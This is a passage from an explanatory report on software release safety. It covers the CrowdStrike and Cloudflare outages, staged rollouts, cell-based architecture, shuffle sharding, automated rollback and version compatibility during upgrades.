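4. A program called the Content Validator checked the rules before release. It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, as the definition said, and passed them.
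5. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. This is an *out-of-bounds read*. The memory just past the end of the list did not hold a valid address, and when the sensor tried to use it as one, Windows crashed.

The four earlier rules had given CrowdStrike confidence in the fifth and sixth, but those four were weak evidence because they all avoided the faulty code in the same way. They would also have passed a canary release. A canary release would almost certainly have stopped the July file, which crashed computers soon after they received it.

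CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals.

### What the outage cost

The most quoted damage estimate comes from Parametrix, which models and insures such losses. It put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). The worldwide total must be higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and most companies outside the United States.

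The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the figure down into $1.94 billion for health care, $1.15 billion for finance, $0.86 billion for air travel and smaller sums for other industries. The airline figure looks low. Parametrix estimated an average loss of $143 million per airline, which implies that the total covers about six airlines, but Delta alone reported losses of $500 million, according to TechInformed. Either Delta suffered more than half of the six airlines' losses, or Parametrix's model underestimated the total.

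Insurance covered little of this. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimated insured losses at between $300 million and $1 billion, partly because many policies pay only when an interruption lasts longer than a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. In July 2026, two years after the outage, Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reported that United was suing one insurer over a $5 million share that its other insurers had matched.

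These sums do not capture harm to patients. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet measurements to find disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. Of those services, 631 were unrelated to clinical care or could not be classified. The measurements show which services went down but not how the disruptions affected patients.

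### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. Computers that had already crashed still had the file on disk. When they restarted, the sensor loaded the file and crashed them again, often before they could connect to the internet and download the corrected version.

Restarting sometimes worked if the download finished before the next crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a wired network for this, because computers connect faster by cable than by wifi. If restarting failed, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart the computer. If the disk was encrypted, they might first need that computer's recovery key. A company that kept its keys on a crashed server had to repair that server first.

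A cloud server has no keyboard for a technician to use, so engineers repaired one by detaching its disk, attaching it to a healthy server, deleting the file there and moving the disk back. They could instead restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, but then they lost any data the server had saved after that copy was made.

IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams?* (2025) describes a campus IT team that had 2,500 crashed computers and needed time to organize itself because it had not decided who was in charge of what. If each repair took 15 minutes, the work would have taken 625 hours, or nearly eight working days for ten people.

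On 22 July, CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques. The next day, it added the faulty file to its list of known threats, which allowed some computers with good connections to recover by themselves. Compared with the week before the outage, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show how many of the crashed ones still needed repair.

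### What CrowdStrike changed

By 6 August 2024, CrowdStrike had repaired or planned to repair each of the faults it had found.

| Fault | Repair | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The definition listed more fields than the sensor supplied | a build tool now checks that the numbers match | 27 July |
| The sensor could read past the end of a list | the sensor checks the length of the list first | written 25 July, due to reach all customers by 9 August |
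| Tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | tests now try a specific pattern in every field | by 6 August |
| The validator relied on the definition | the validator compares rules with what the sensor supplies | due by 19 August |
| Updates reached all customers together | a canary, then successive rings with bake time between them | by 6 August |

The length check alone would have prevented the crash. A staged rollout is more widely useful because it can also catch faults nobody thought to check for.

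CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. The sensor now switches a computer to safe mode automatically if it detects that the computer keeps crashing. This addresses the costliest part of the 2024 outage, the need to visit computers one at a time. Customers can also set separate schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or lock a system to one version of the rules.

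Locking a system stops its sensor from getting updates, and CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from a US non-profit that advises on security, warns that a sensor without updates becomes less effective over time. Delaying updates protects a customer only if someone else installs them first. If every hospital waits a day for others to try the new rules, they all get the rules together a day late, unless CrowdStrike's early rings include computers similar to theirs.

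There is little evidence of how well the changes work. *One Year Later* does not say how many bad updates the rings have stopped or how many computers have recovered by themselves. Dustin Childs, who works for a competitor, told TechTarget in 2024 that he doubted CrowdStrike was being fully transparent, although he thought it had handled the crisis fairly well. CrowdStrike has continued to pay outside experts to review its code and procedures, but *One Year Later* gives none of their findings.

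### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, a routine data file stopped most of the traffic on Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and the file lists the *features*, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new version of the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine.

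Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a program built the file by asking a database for the names of all the columns in a certain table. The request did not specify a database name, which had not mattered while only one database was visible to the program. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions as part of a security improvement. This made an underlying database with the same columns visible too, so the new file contained duplicates.

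Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for up to 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Prince describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled. The code that read the file reported an error, and the program that directs customers' traffic crashed because it had no instructions for handling that error.

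An older version of that program, which still served some customers, kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors.

The engineers had rolled out the permissions change gradually, a few database machines at a time. This did not limit the damage, because any database machine could produce the file sent to the whole network. If a quarter of the machines had the new permissions, about one file in four would be bad.

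It also made the fault harder to diagnose. The network failed when a bad file arrived and recovered when a good one replaced it. Cloudflare's engineers had rarely seen an internal error behave like this, so they suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down as well.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
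| 11:05 | engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | an automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | engineers reduce the damage by moving two services to the older traffic program |
| 13:37 | engineers, now confident that the bot file is the trigger, concentrate on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | they stop new files and finish testing the earlier one |
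| 14:30 | the earlier file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | the last services recover |

Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took another two hours to identify the file as the cause. Once engineers had tested the earlier version, sending it out took only minutes. The recovery then overloaded Cloudflare's dashboard until about 15:30 because so many customers tried to log in at once. Prince calls the outage Cloudflare's worst since 2019.

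### Snapstone and the last known good file

Cloudflare already released software in stages, a process that *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) calls Health Mediated Deployment. Each team chooses its own stages and health checks, and a failed check triggers an automatic rollback.

After the December outage, Cloudflare prioritized extending this process to configuration. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. A new tool called Snapstone packages a configuration change so that it can go through stages and health checks like a software release. Teams decide what counts as a package, which might be a data file like the one in November or a single control setting like the one in December. Previously, each team had to build its own staging for configuration, and many had not.

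Cloudflare also changed what a server does when it can't use a new file. It now keeps using the last known good version, which the company calls "fail stale". The process works roughly as follows:

1. The server checks that it can read the new file and that the file is within its limits.
2. If so, it switches to the new file and keeps a copy of the old one.
3. If not, it rejects the new file and continues with the old one.
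4. If it has no old file, perhaps because the server has just been installed, it follows a rule chosen in advance for that feature. Bot Management fails open, so requests go through without a reliable score.

In November, this would have left Cloudflare with slightly outdated bot detection instead of an outage. But the check in step 1 catches only files that are unreadable or break a known limit. A file that passes can still be wrong, for example if it makes every request look like a bot. To catch such a file, Cloudflare needs Snapstone's stages and must also measure something the file would change, such as the share of visitors turned away.

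A file also gets less useful as it ages. If the shop's fraud rules stop updating and nobody notices, the server may still be using last month's rules when a new fraud begins. The server should therefore raise an alarm when its file gets too old.

Falling back is harder when the new file crashes the whole computer, as CrowdStrike's did, because the program can't load the old file after it has crashed. To handle this, the program can write a marker to disk before it loads a new file and delete the marker once it has run safely for a while. If the program finds the marker when it next starts, it loads the old file instead. The program must not delete the marker too soon, because a faulty file may not cause a crash right away. CrowdStrike's file loaded without trouble and crashed the computer only when Windows next reported activity on a named pipe.

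Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is a reasonable prediction based on the design rather than a test result. In February 2026, while the work was still under way, a Cloudflare clean-up job withdrew customers' address prefixes and caused another outage. Changes to the address database still took effect immediately then. Tuber and Trumic write that Cloudflare was building a way to restore a known good snapshot of that database but had not yet put it into production.

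### How much speed is worth

Security companies have good reasons to release updates quickly. CrowdStrike argues that it has to respond as quickly as attackers move, and a detection rule that arrives after a break-in is of little use.

But much of what these companies send by the fast route isn't urgent. CrowdStrike's July file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, using a feature it had released almost five months earlier. Cloudflare's November file was a routine refresh. Cloudflare concluded in its December plan that it rarely needs to make changes almost instantly.

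If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited 15 minutes, at most about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If losses fell in proportion, Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses would have been $54 million. Losses might have been lower still, since an airline can keep flying with 1% of its computers down.

CrowdStrike would have had to monitor the 1% of computers in the first stage separately to notice if they stopped connecting. The total number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so losing the entire first stage could have looked like ordinary variation.

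The first stage delays every update by 15 minutes for the other 99% of computers. Suppose CrowdStrike sends ten updates a day and one every five years, or one in 18,250, is as bad as July's. The first stage would then prevent about 8.4 million crashes in five years, or 460 per update. The delay is therefore worthwhile unless attackers break into more than 460 additional computers during an average 15-minute wait, a rate of 1,840 an hour.

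This treats a break-in as no worse than a crash, but it can be far worse, because an intruder on one laptop may be able to reach a hospital's whole network. The last column of the table shows the results if a break-in does 1,000 times as much damage as a crash.

| Length of first stage | Break-ins per hour that would cancel the benefit, if a break-in is as bad as a crash | The same, if a break-in is 1,000 times as bad |
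|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27,700 | 28 |
| 15 minutes | 1,840 | 1.8 |
| 1 hour | 460 | 0.5 |
| 24 hours | 19 | 0.02 |

These rates are averages over all updates and include only break-ins that the update would have prevented. Many updates prevent none in their first 15 minutes, so a 15-minute stage is probably worthwhile for routine updates even under the harsher assumption. A full day is much harder to justify for rules that respond to current attacks. During a fast-spreading attack, even 15 minutes may be too long, but a one-minute trial on a few thousand computers would still catch a file that crashes them almost immediately, provided that the company notices that quickly that they have stopped responding.

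A company could have two rollout processes, a normal one with several stages and an emergency one with a very short first stage. It would need a rule about who may use the emergency process and for what. Otherwise, teams will be tempted to use it for everything, because it is faster and nobody notices the added risk until a bad file goes out.

The right length for the first stage also depends on how often a file changes. Cloudflare's bot file changes every five minutes, so with a 15-minute first stage, three versions would be in that stage at once, and each would be at least 15 minutes old when it reached most servers. Cloudflare could test only every third version, but most servers would then use files between 15 and 30 minutes old. A one-minute stage would suit this file better, because the servers crashed as soon as they loaded the faulty version, and each version would finish its trial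 before the next one was ready.

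## Dividing a system into cells to limit damage

A staged rollout limits damage only while it is in progress. Once every server runs the new version, a hidden defect or one customer's unusual request can take down the whole service. Some companies therefore divide their services permanently into cells, self-contained copies that each handle only some customers.

### What a cell contains

Suppose the online shop also runs websites for 1,000 other retailers on 30 servers and one database. One retailer uploads a product list with an error that crashes any server that reads it. When one server crashes, the others take over its work, read the same list and crash too, until all 1,000 websites are down.

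If the company had divided its 30 servers into ten cells, each with three servers, a database and 100 retailers, the list could have crashed only three servers. The other 900 retailers' websites would have stayed online.

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Ideally, a cell has everything it needs to serve its customers and never calls another cell. AWS warns that calls between cells can quickly cancel the benefit of dividing the system.

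Cells do not automatically reduce total downtime. Ten cells have ten times as many failures, and each failure affects a tenth of the customers. AWS expects an improvement because small cells are easier to test and quicker to repair, but it gives no measurements.

AWS suggests asking whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to have every request fail. The first may do less harm when shoppers who see an error can reload the page. Each of the 1,000 retailers might then lose only a few sales, whereas in the second case 50 retailers would lose all their sales. Cells are most useful against faults that would otherwise spread to everyone, like the product list fault.

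### How the router assigns customers

A *cell router* receives each request, identifies the customer it concerns and sends it to that customer's cell. AWS describes several ways to assign customers to cells.

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | lists the cell of every customer | the table can get very large |
| Ranges | customers 1 to 100 go to cell 1, and so on | several busy customers may land in one cell |
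| Remainder | hashes the customer's ID, divides by the number of cells and uses the remainder | adding an eleventh cell moves about 91% of customers |
| Buckets | hashes each ID into one of many thousand buckets, and a short table assigns buckets to cells | some cells may get more traffic than others |

With buckets, adding an eleventh cell moves only about 9% of customers. AWS also recommends a list of exceptions so that engineers can place particular customers by hand, for example to move the retailer with the faulty product list into its own cell.

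Separate control software creates cells, assigns new customers to them and moves existing customers between them. To move a retailer, it copies the data to the new cell, makes that copy the official one, redirects requests and deletes the old data. AWS expects this software to fail more often than the router because it does more complicated work. The router should therefore keep the list of assignments in memory, so that existing websites stay open if the control software breaks, even though no new retailers can join.

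### How large a cell should be

Each cell has a maximum size, and the company adds cells as it grows. Engineers find a safe maximum by overloading a test cell. If the cell breaks at 3,000 requests a second, they might set the limit at 2,000. Services often fail in new ways as they grow, and the limit keeps every cell at a size the engineers have already tested. A cell still has to be big enough for the largest customer.

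Smaller cells limit damage better but need more spare capacity. AWS points out that a company can divide the servers it already has instead of buying a second set. But suppose the company wants one spare server in every cell, in case another breaks down:

| Cells | Retailers affected if one cell fails | Spare servers | Extra cost on 30 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 200 | 5 | 17% |
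| 10 | 100 | 10 | 33% |
| 30 | about 33 | 30 | 100% |

The company also has to build the router and the tools for running many copies of the service. AWS recommends cells mainly for services where any downtime is very costly, and a shop with 12 servers probably doesn't need them.

### Releasing one cell at a time

AWS recommends deploying new software in waves of cells, starting with a single canary cell. A canary on one server usually shares a database with the control group, so if the new version sends ten times as many queries, the database slows down for both groups and hides the difference between them. A canary cell has its own database, so the slowdown stays inside the cell and shows up clearly in the comparison.

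GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, is moving from a single large installation with a shared database to cells. GitLab's *Application Deployment with a Cellular Architecture* (2024) sets out a plan to group cells into rings. A release must succeed in one ring before it moves to the next, and staff can stop it at any point.

GitLab later simplified the plan in *Cells ADR 022*. A new version must pass tests in a test cell without customers before it reaches cells with customers. A failure in the new cells does not stop releases to the old installation, because GitLab does not yet trust the new deployment process enough. The new cells may therefore fall several versions behind, and release managers get an alert if the gap grows too large. The 2024 plan also warned that the first cells would have to go offline for a rollback, so cells do not make a release easier to undo.

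GitLab can't yet show whether cells reduce outages. In February, it was still planning to move inactive accounts to its first production cell, according to GitLab's *Draft* (2026). The main aim is to relieve an overloaded database (GitLab, *Protocells*, 2026).

### Shuffle sharding

All customers in an ordinary cell share the same machines, so one customer can cause an outage for all the others. *Shuffle sharding* reduces this risk by giving each customer its own small combination of machines. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example with eight machines, two of which are assigned to each customer.

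There are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose one customer's requests break both of its machines. Another customer with a randomly chosen pair could have:

- the same two machines, which is 1 pair of the 28
- one broken machine and one of the six healthy ones, which is 2 × 6 = 12 pairs
- two healthy machines, which is 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs.

The alternative is to divide the eight machines into four fixed pairs and assign a quarter of the customers to each pair. The table compares the two arrangements for a service with 2,800 other customers.

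| | Four fixed pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lose both machines | 700 (1/4) | 100 (1/28) |
| Lose one machine | 0 | 1,200 (12/28) |
| Lose neither | 2,100 (3/4) | 1,500 (15/28) |

An older AWS article, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 pairs instead of 28, because it counts machines 3 and 5 separately from machines 5 and 3.

The advantage grows quickly with more machines. With 100 machines and five per customer, there are 75,287,520 possible sets. The number of sets that include exactly two of the five broken machines is the number of ways to choose two of those five (10) times the number of ways to choose three of the 95 healthy ones (138,415). That is 1,384,150 sets, or 1.8% of the total. The same method gives the other rows.

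| Machines lost out of five | Share of other customers | Number in a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 770,000 |
| One | 21% | 211,000 |
| Two | 1.8% | 18,400 |
| Three | 0.06% | 590 |
| Four | 0.0006% | 6 |
| All five | 0.0000013% | 0.01 |

If the company had used 20 fixed groups of five machines instead, 50,000 of the million customers would have lost everything.

### Why customers' software must retry

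Shuffle sharding helps only if a customer's software tries another assigned machine when one fails. In the example with eight machines, suppose the software picks one of its two machines at random for each request and never retries. The 100 customers who lost both machines see all their requests fail, and the 1,200 who lost one see half their requests fail. If all customers send equal traffic, 25% of requests fail, the same as with fixed pairs, but the failures affect more customers. Retrying on the other machine lowers the failure rate to 1/28, or 3.6%.

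Retries must stay within each customer's own set of machines. If a load balancer passed the harmful requests to other machines, those requests could break all eight. The software should also stop after trying each machine once or twice. Roblox (2023), the gaming platform, warns that persistent retries can overload every copy of a service.

Shuffle sharding needs less spare capacity than fixed pairs. When one machine in a fixed pair fails, the other has to do twice its usual work. With random pairs, the failed machine's customers rely on second machines spread across the other seven, so each of those does about 14% more work.

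Shuffle sharding is harder to use for stored data, because a customer's data has to be on every machine in its set. Engineers at Uber write that when software may place copies of data on any machine, nearly every machine shares data with every other, so a change to one can affect them all. AWS therefore uses shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells.

### Amazon Route 53

Route 53 is AWS's service for answering DNS queries, or address lookups. Attackers often try to take a website offline by flooding its DNS servers with queries. While building Route 53, AWS calculated that enough filtering equipment to protect every customer would cost tens of millions of dollars, so it used shuffle sharding instead.

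Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers, and each customer's domain gets four, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS also makes sure that no two domains share more than two servers. If the servers were chosen only at random, about 5,600 pairs among a million domains would share three or four.

If an attack overwhelms all four of one domain's servers, every other domain still has at least two. DNS suits this method because software that looks up addresses normally tries another server when one does not answer. AWS can also move the attacked domain to separate capacity. AWS states that other customers won't notice such an attack, but it publishes no figures on how attacks have affected domains that share servers with the target.

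### What cells cannot isolate

Every cell depends on the router. GitLab's *Cells* warns that a change to its routing rules could affect the whole site, so GitLab applies new rules to 5% of requests first, and then to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

Sign-in is also hard to divide, since one person may belong to organizations in different cells. GitLab's *Protocells Code Yellow Interlock* lists a shared sign-in system among the project's critical dependencies because many features rely on it. If such a system fails, users can't sign in even if their cells are healthy.

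Shared control software can cause even longer outages. In October 2021, Roblox was down for 73 hours. All its back-end services relied on one cluster of Consul, a program that helps services find and connect to each other. Roblox (2022) reports that important monitoring tools also relied on Consul, which made the cause much harder to find. Roblox then began dividing its data centres into cells of about 1,400 machines. By December 2023, cells handled more than 70% of its back-end traffic at peak times. But if every cell still used the same Consul cluster, a failure there could stop them all.

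When a company copies data to every cell, any errors in the data reach them all. Blank policy fields spread this way and crashed Google's Service Control in every region.

Moving traffic away from a failing cell can also spread the failure. Roblox gives the example of a "query of death", a request that breaks any cell that handles it, including a healthy cell the router sends it to. Ordinary traffic can also overload the remaining machines if they lack the capacity for it, as in Microsoft's gateway outage. AWS did not design cells to take over each other's customers, and accepts that some customers will be offline until engineers repair their cell.

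At Slack, by contrast, each cell is an availability zone, and any zone can serve any customer. In 2021, a faulty network link in one zone caused errors for users, although the other zones were working. Engineers could see which zone was at fault but had no quick way to direct traffic away from it. They have since built a control meant to move most traffic out of a zone within five minutes. If Slack splits its traffic evenly between three zones, each needs enough spare capacity to take 50% more traffic when another is emptied.

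Slack's method works well when the zone's equipment is at fault, but it is dangerous when the requests themselves are causing the failure. Engineers often can't tell at first which is the cause, but they can move 1% of the traffic and check that the receiving cell stays healthy before moving the rest.

Finally, cells that run the same version have the same defects. If the retailers' website software can't handle the date 1 January, all ten cells fail at midnight, even if the company took a month to roll the software out. Cells help when the trigger is local, such as one customer's data or a surge of traffic in one cell.

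### Updating free customers first

Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Its *Code Orange* (2026) gives the example of Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network. One copy of Workers handles only customers on the free plan and gets new versions first. Cloudflare updates the most critical groups last and more slowly.

Cloudflare already released software to employees first and then to free customers. If free and paying customers are served by separate processes, or running copies of a program, a version that crashes under free customers' traffic should leave the paying customers' processes running. This separation is probably weaker than in AWS's cells, because Cloudflare describes dividing only processes. If those processes share a machine, a fault that crashes the machine would stop all of them.

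The arrangement lets Cloudflare release often. In one week in April 2026, it started more than 50 Workers deployments, many of which overlapped. Cloudflare now expects a faulty version to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system rolls it back.

Free customers therefore bear most of the risk of new versions, and paying customers benefit from the testing. This is easy to defend commercially, since free customers pay nothing and can leave. They also get improvements and security fixes first. But the price of a plan is a poor measure of the harm an outage would do. An outage may do more harm at a charity's crisis helpline on a free plan than at a company that pays for a website few people visit.

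The risk can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a company makes 50 releases a week and one in 500 is faulty, which is about five faulty releases a year. If it has ten cells of free customers and always updates the same one first, customers in that cell have about five outages a year and the others have almost none. If the company rotates which cell it updates first, each free customer has about one outage every two years.

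Companies can also let customers decline a move to a new cell. GitLab's *UX : Organization user migration process for Protocells* proposes moving inactive free customers first, with 30 days to opt out. This is a reasonable safeguard for people who read the notice, but inactive customers are the least likely to see it.

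## Making a release safe to roll back

Stages and cells limit how many customers a bad release reaches, but those customers have a broken service until the release is rolled back. Many companies let software start the rollback because it reacts faster than an engineer who has to log in first. After a rollback, the old version sometimes can't handle data that the new version wrote.

### An automated rollback, step by step

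Most deployments at AWS run without anyone watching them. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) explains how its software rolls back the bad ones. Suppose the online shop uses a similar process and has installed a new checkout on four of its 12 servers when orders start to fail.

1. An alarm goes off because the error rate, latency or another metric has crossed a limit. It pages the engineer on call, and it also starts a rollback if a deployment is under way or still in its bake time.
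2. The deployment tool stops updating servers. AWS also blocks new deployments while the alarm is on, though developers can override the block to deploy a repair.
3. The tool selects the version to return to, usually the one that ran before. AWS stores each version as a package that can't change afterwards, so the shop would get back exactly the same code.
4. The tool reinstalls that version in batches. Some AWS teams update 5% of their machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time. If a batch takes ten minutes, a full rollout takes 200 minutes and a full rollback about 30.
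5. Engineers check that the alarm has cleared and orders are going through again. If they aren't, the release may not have been the cause.

AWS's *Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* recommends putting customers first and rolling back before anyone knows whether the release is to blame. This makes sense if rollbacks are quick and safe, since engineers can look for the cause after service is restored. In a blue/green deployment, rolling back only involves redirecting traffic to the old servers. AWS suggests basing how long to keep them running on how long the team usually takes to detect a failure.

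If a fault entered the code several releases ago, rolling back to the previous version won't remove it, so engineers need to be able to choose an older one. The downgrade menu at DoltHub, a database company, used to list only the five newest releases, so a customer who had upgraded from an older release might have had to call support to get it back (DoltHub, 2026). DoltHub has since added recently deployed versions to the menu.

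Reinstalling the old version doesn't restore the whole machine. According to AWS's *Redeploy and roll back a deployment with CodeDeploy*, CodeDeploy rolls back by deploying an old version as a new deployment. It removes the files it installed but leaves any that the release's scripts created. If the failed release deleted files that someone had added by hand, the rollback doesn't bring them back.

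### False alarms and overloaded servers

A change to one service can cause errors in another, so a serious alarm in any of an AWS team's services rolls back all the team's deployments in that region. If the shop's team were updating checkout, search and invoicing together and search failed, the rollback would also remove two good releases. The team would have to deploy them again, but the faster recovery is usually worth the extra work.

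Missing data can also trigger a rollback. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* says the company's configuration tool restores the previous settings if an alarm has too little data. This is sensible for a metric that should always have data, such as the number of requests. But if the shop sets an alarm on refunds, a good change may be rolled back at three in the morning because there are no refund requests at that hour.

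CodeDeploy treats a rollback as a new deployment, so an alarm that is still on may make the rollback fail too. AWS's *CreateDeployment* suggests overriding the alarm in such cases to install a version known to work.

Rollbacks can also overload a service, because servers can't handle requests while they reinstall the old version. If nearly all requests are failing and customers' apps try each one twice, traffic almost doubles. With four of 12 servers out for reinstallation, each of the other eight then gets about three times its usual load. AWS services have enough capacity for normal traffic with a third of their machines out, but retries can push traffic well above normal. Restarted servers may also send a burst of requests to a shared database, as Google's did in Iowa in June 2025. Smaller batches keep more servers available but slow down the rollback, so engineers may have to turn away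 some customers until the old version is running.

Sometimes the overload continues after the original cause has gone. SentinelOne's *Irreversible Failures* describes outages of this kind as the worst and gives the example of a five-hour DynamoDB outage in September 2015. Nobody had noticed that a fairly new feature had increased the amount of data that storage servers fetched from a central service.

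### Backward and forward compatibility

A new version is *backward compatible* if it can read the data and messages that the old version produced, which an upgrade requires. The old version is *forward compatible* if it can read what the new version produces, which a rollback requires. A rolling deployment needs both even without a rollback, because old and new servers run at the same time and read each other's data. In its guide to rollback safety, AWS uses "backwards compatible" more broadly for any version that engineers can roll back without errors.

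AWS has found that changes to how programs store or exchange data are the most common reason a rollback is impossible. For example, a new version might compress its files to save space. After a rollback, the old version can't read the compressed files.

Changing a single number can make a release unsafe to roll back. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are working, and each closes the connection if a signal is late. A new version sends the signal every ten seconds. Old servers will cut off healthy new ones during both the rollout and a rollback. No data format has changed, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem.

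Some additions are harmless if programs ignore fields they don't recognize. The old version should also keep those fields when it saves a record. Otherwise, an old server that updates the address on an order might erase the delivery date that a new server had added.

etcd, the database in which Kubernetes stores its objects, introduced support for downgrades in version 3.6. Zhang (2024), in *Empowering etcd Reliability*, explains that it relies on recording the version of the storage format and on a formal description of the data file. With this information, the software can tell whether an older version would understand the data.

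### Two-phase deployment

Engineers can make many incompatible changes safe by dividing them into two deployments. AWS gives the example of switching a service's stored records from XML to JSON, another text format. A shop might store an order for two mugs as `<order><item>mug</item><quantity>2</quantity></order>` in XML and as `{"item": "mug", "quantity": 2}` in JSON.

To switch from XML to JSON, the shop first installs a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. Once all 12 servers run it, the shop installs another version that writes JSON. If the shop made the switch in one deployment, the first updated server would start writing JSON that the other 11 couldn't read.

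| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe to return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, original | XML | XML | – |
| V2, *prepare* | XML and JSON | XML | V1, until any server writes JSON |
| V3, *activate* | XML and JSON | JSON | V2 |

Going back from V2 to V1 is safe because all records are still in XML. Going back from V3 to V2 is safe because V2 can read the JSON records V3 wrote. Going back from V3 to V1 is unsafe as soon as one server has stored an order in JSON, even if that server has since gone back to V2.

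The shop therefore can't return to V1 once it starts installing V3. AWS usually waits a few days between the two phases to make sure it won't need V1 again. Keeping other changes out of V2 helps, because any of them could contain a bug that makes the team want V1 back. A few days won't reveal every fault, though. Microsoft's gateway defect took more than three months to cause an outage, and a team that found a fault that late would have to repair V2 or V3 rather than return to V1.

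All the servers must have V2 before the second phase begins. Some deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so one server could still be running V1. If one in 12 of the shop's servers is still running V1, about 8% of attempts to read new orders will fail. The AWS engineer who wrote the guide once coordinated a change to how huge numbers of DynamoDB servers communicate, and he checked that each phase had succeeded on every server.

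After the second phase, the shop still can't remove the code that reads XML, because its old orders are in that format. It first has to rewrite them all in JSON, which AWS calls *backfilling*. A fourth version could then read only JSON. Rolling back from V4 to V3 would be safe, but rolling back directly to V2 would not, because V2 would write new orders in XML, which servers still running V4 couldn't read.

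When one service writes data that another reads, the order in which they are updated or rolled back also matters. Suppose a shop's checkout service writes orders and its warehouse service reads them. To release a new order format, the shop updates the warehouse service first, so that it can read the new orders when they arrive. To undo the release, the shop rolls back the checkout service first. If it rolled back the warehouse service first, the checkout service would keep sending orders that the warehouse service could no longer read.

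Two-phase deployment is slow. A worldwide deployment at AWS typically takes four or five working days, so two deployments three days apart would take 11 to 13 days. Two-phase deployment also requires engineers to remember which change has reached which phase. In the talk *Escaping Version Skew*, OpenAI engineer Ostrow (2026) argues that managing these steps by hand is too much work and that software should enforce them. Ostrow also points out that a format change can break database records, requests already on their way, and data waiting in queues or caches.

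### How often versions clash

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase and the file system HDFS. The researchers searched the projects' bug reports for the word "upgrade" and excluded bugs that would also affect a fresh installation of the new version.

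Incompatibility between two versions caused 63% of the failures. The problem was in stored data in 60% of these cases and in messages between machines in the other 40%. Most of the remaining failures came from the upgrade process interfering with normal work. In one HDFS case, a program waited 30 seconds for a machine to restart, but the upgrade took longer, so the program wrongly marked the machine as broken and stopped sending it copies of new data.

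Two thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with a quarter in an earlier study of failures in general. Developers caught only 37% of the failures before release. These figures don't show how often upgrades fail, since the sample contains only failures. The sample may underrepresent problems that people solved by rolling back, because they had less reason to report them.

None of the failures took more than three machines to reproduce, and nearly 90% happened every time with the right versions and operations. Zhang and colleagues therefore built DUPTester, which runs a system's existing tests across an upgrade and looks for crashes and errors. They also built DUPChecker, which compares the data formats declared in the source code of two versions.

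One of the bugs found with DUPTester also affected rollback. Cassandra 4.0 would not start if it found tables in a certain old format, but by then it had already written log files. When users tried to return to version 3.11.4, that version couldn't read the new logs and crashed as well.

*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that finds bugs DUPTester misses. The tool generates random sequences of database commands, runs them on the old version, upgrades the system and checks whether it still gives the same answers. In one Cassandra bug it found, a user creates a row and an index, empties the table and deletes the index. After the upgrade, the deleted data reappears, and a company that had emptied the table to protect its customers' privacy might not notice.

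| Tool | What it found | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| DUPTester | 20 new failures in four systems | reproduced only 5 of 15 known failures |
| DUPChecker | 878 incompatibilities in seven systems | checks only certain kinds of declared format |
| UpFuzz | 15 new data-format bugs in three systems, of which 6 crash the system and 4 lose or corrupt data | tests only upgrades that stop the whole system |

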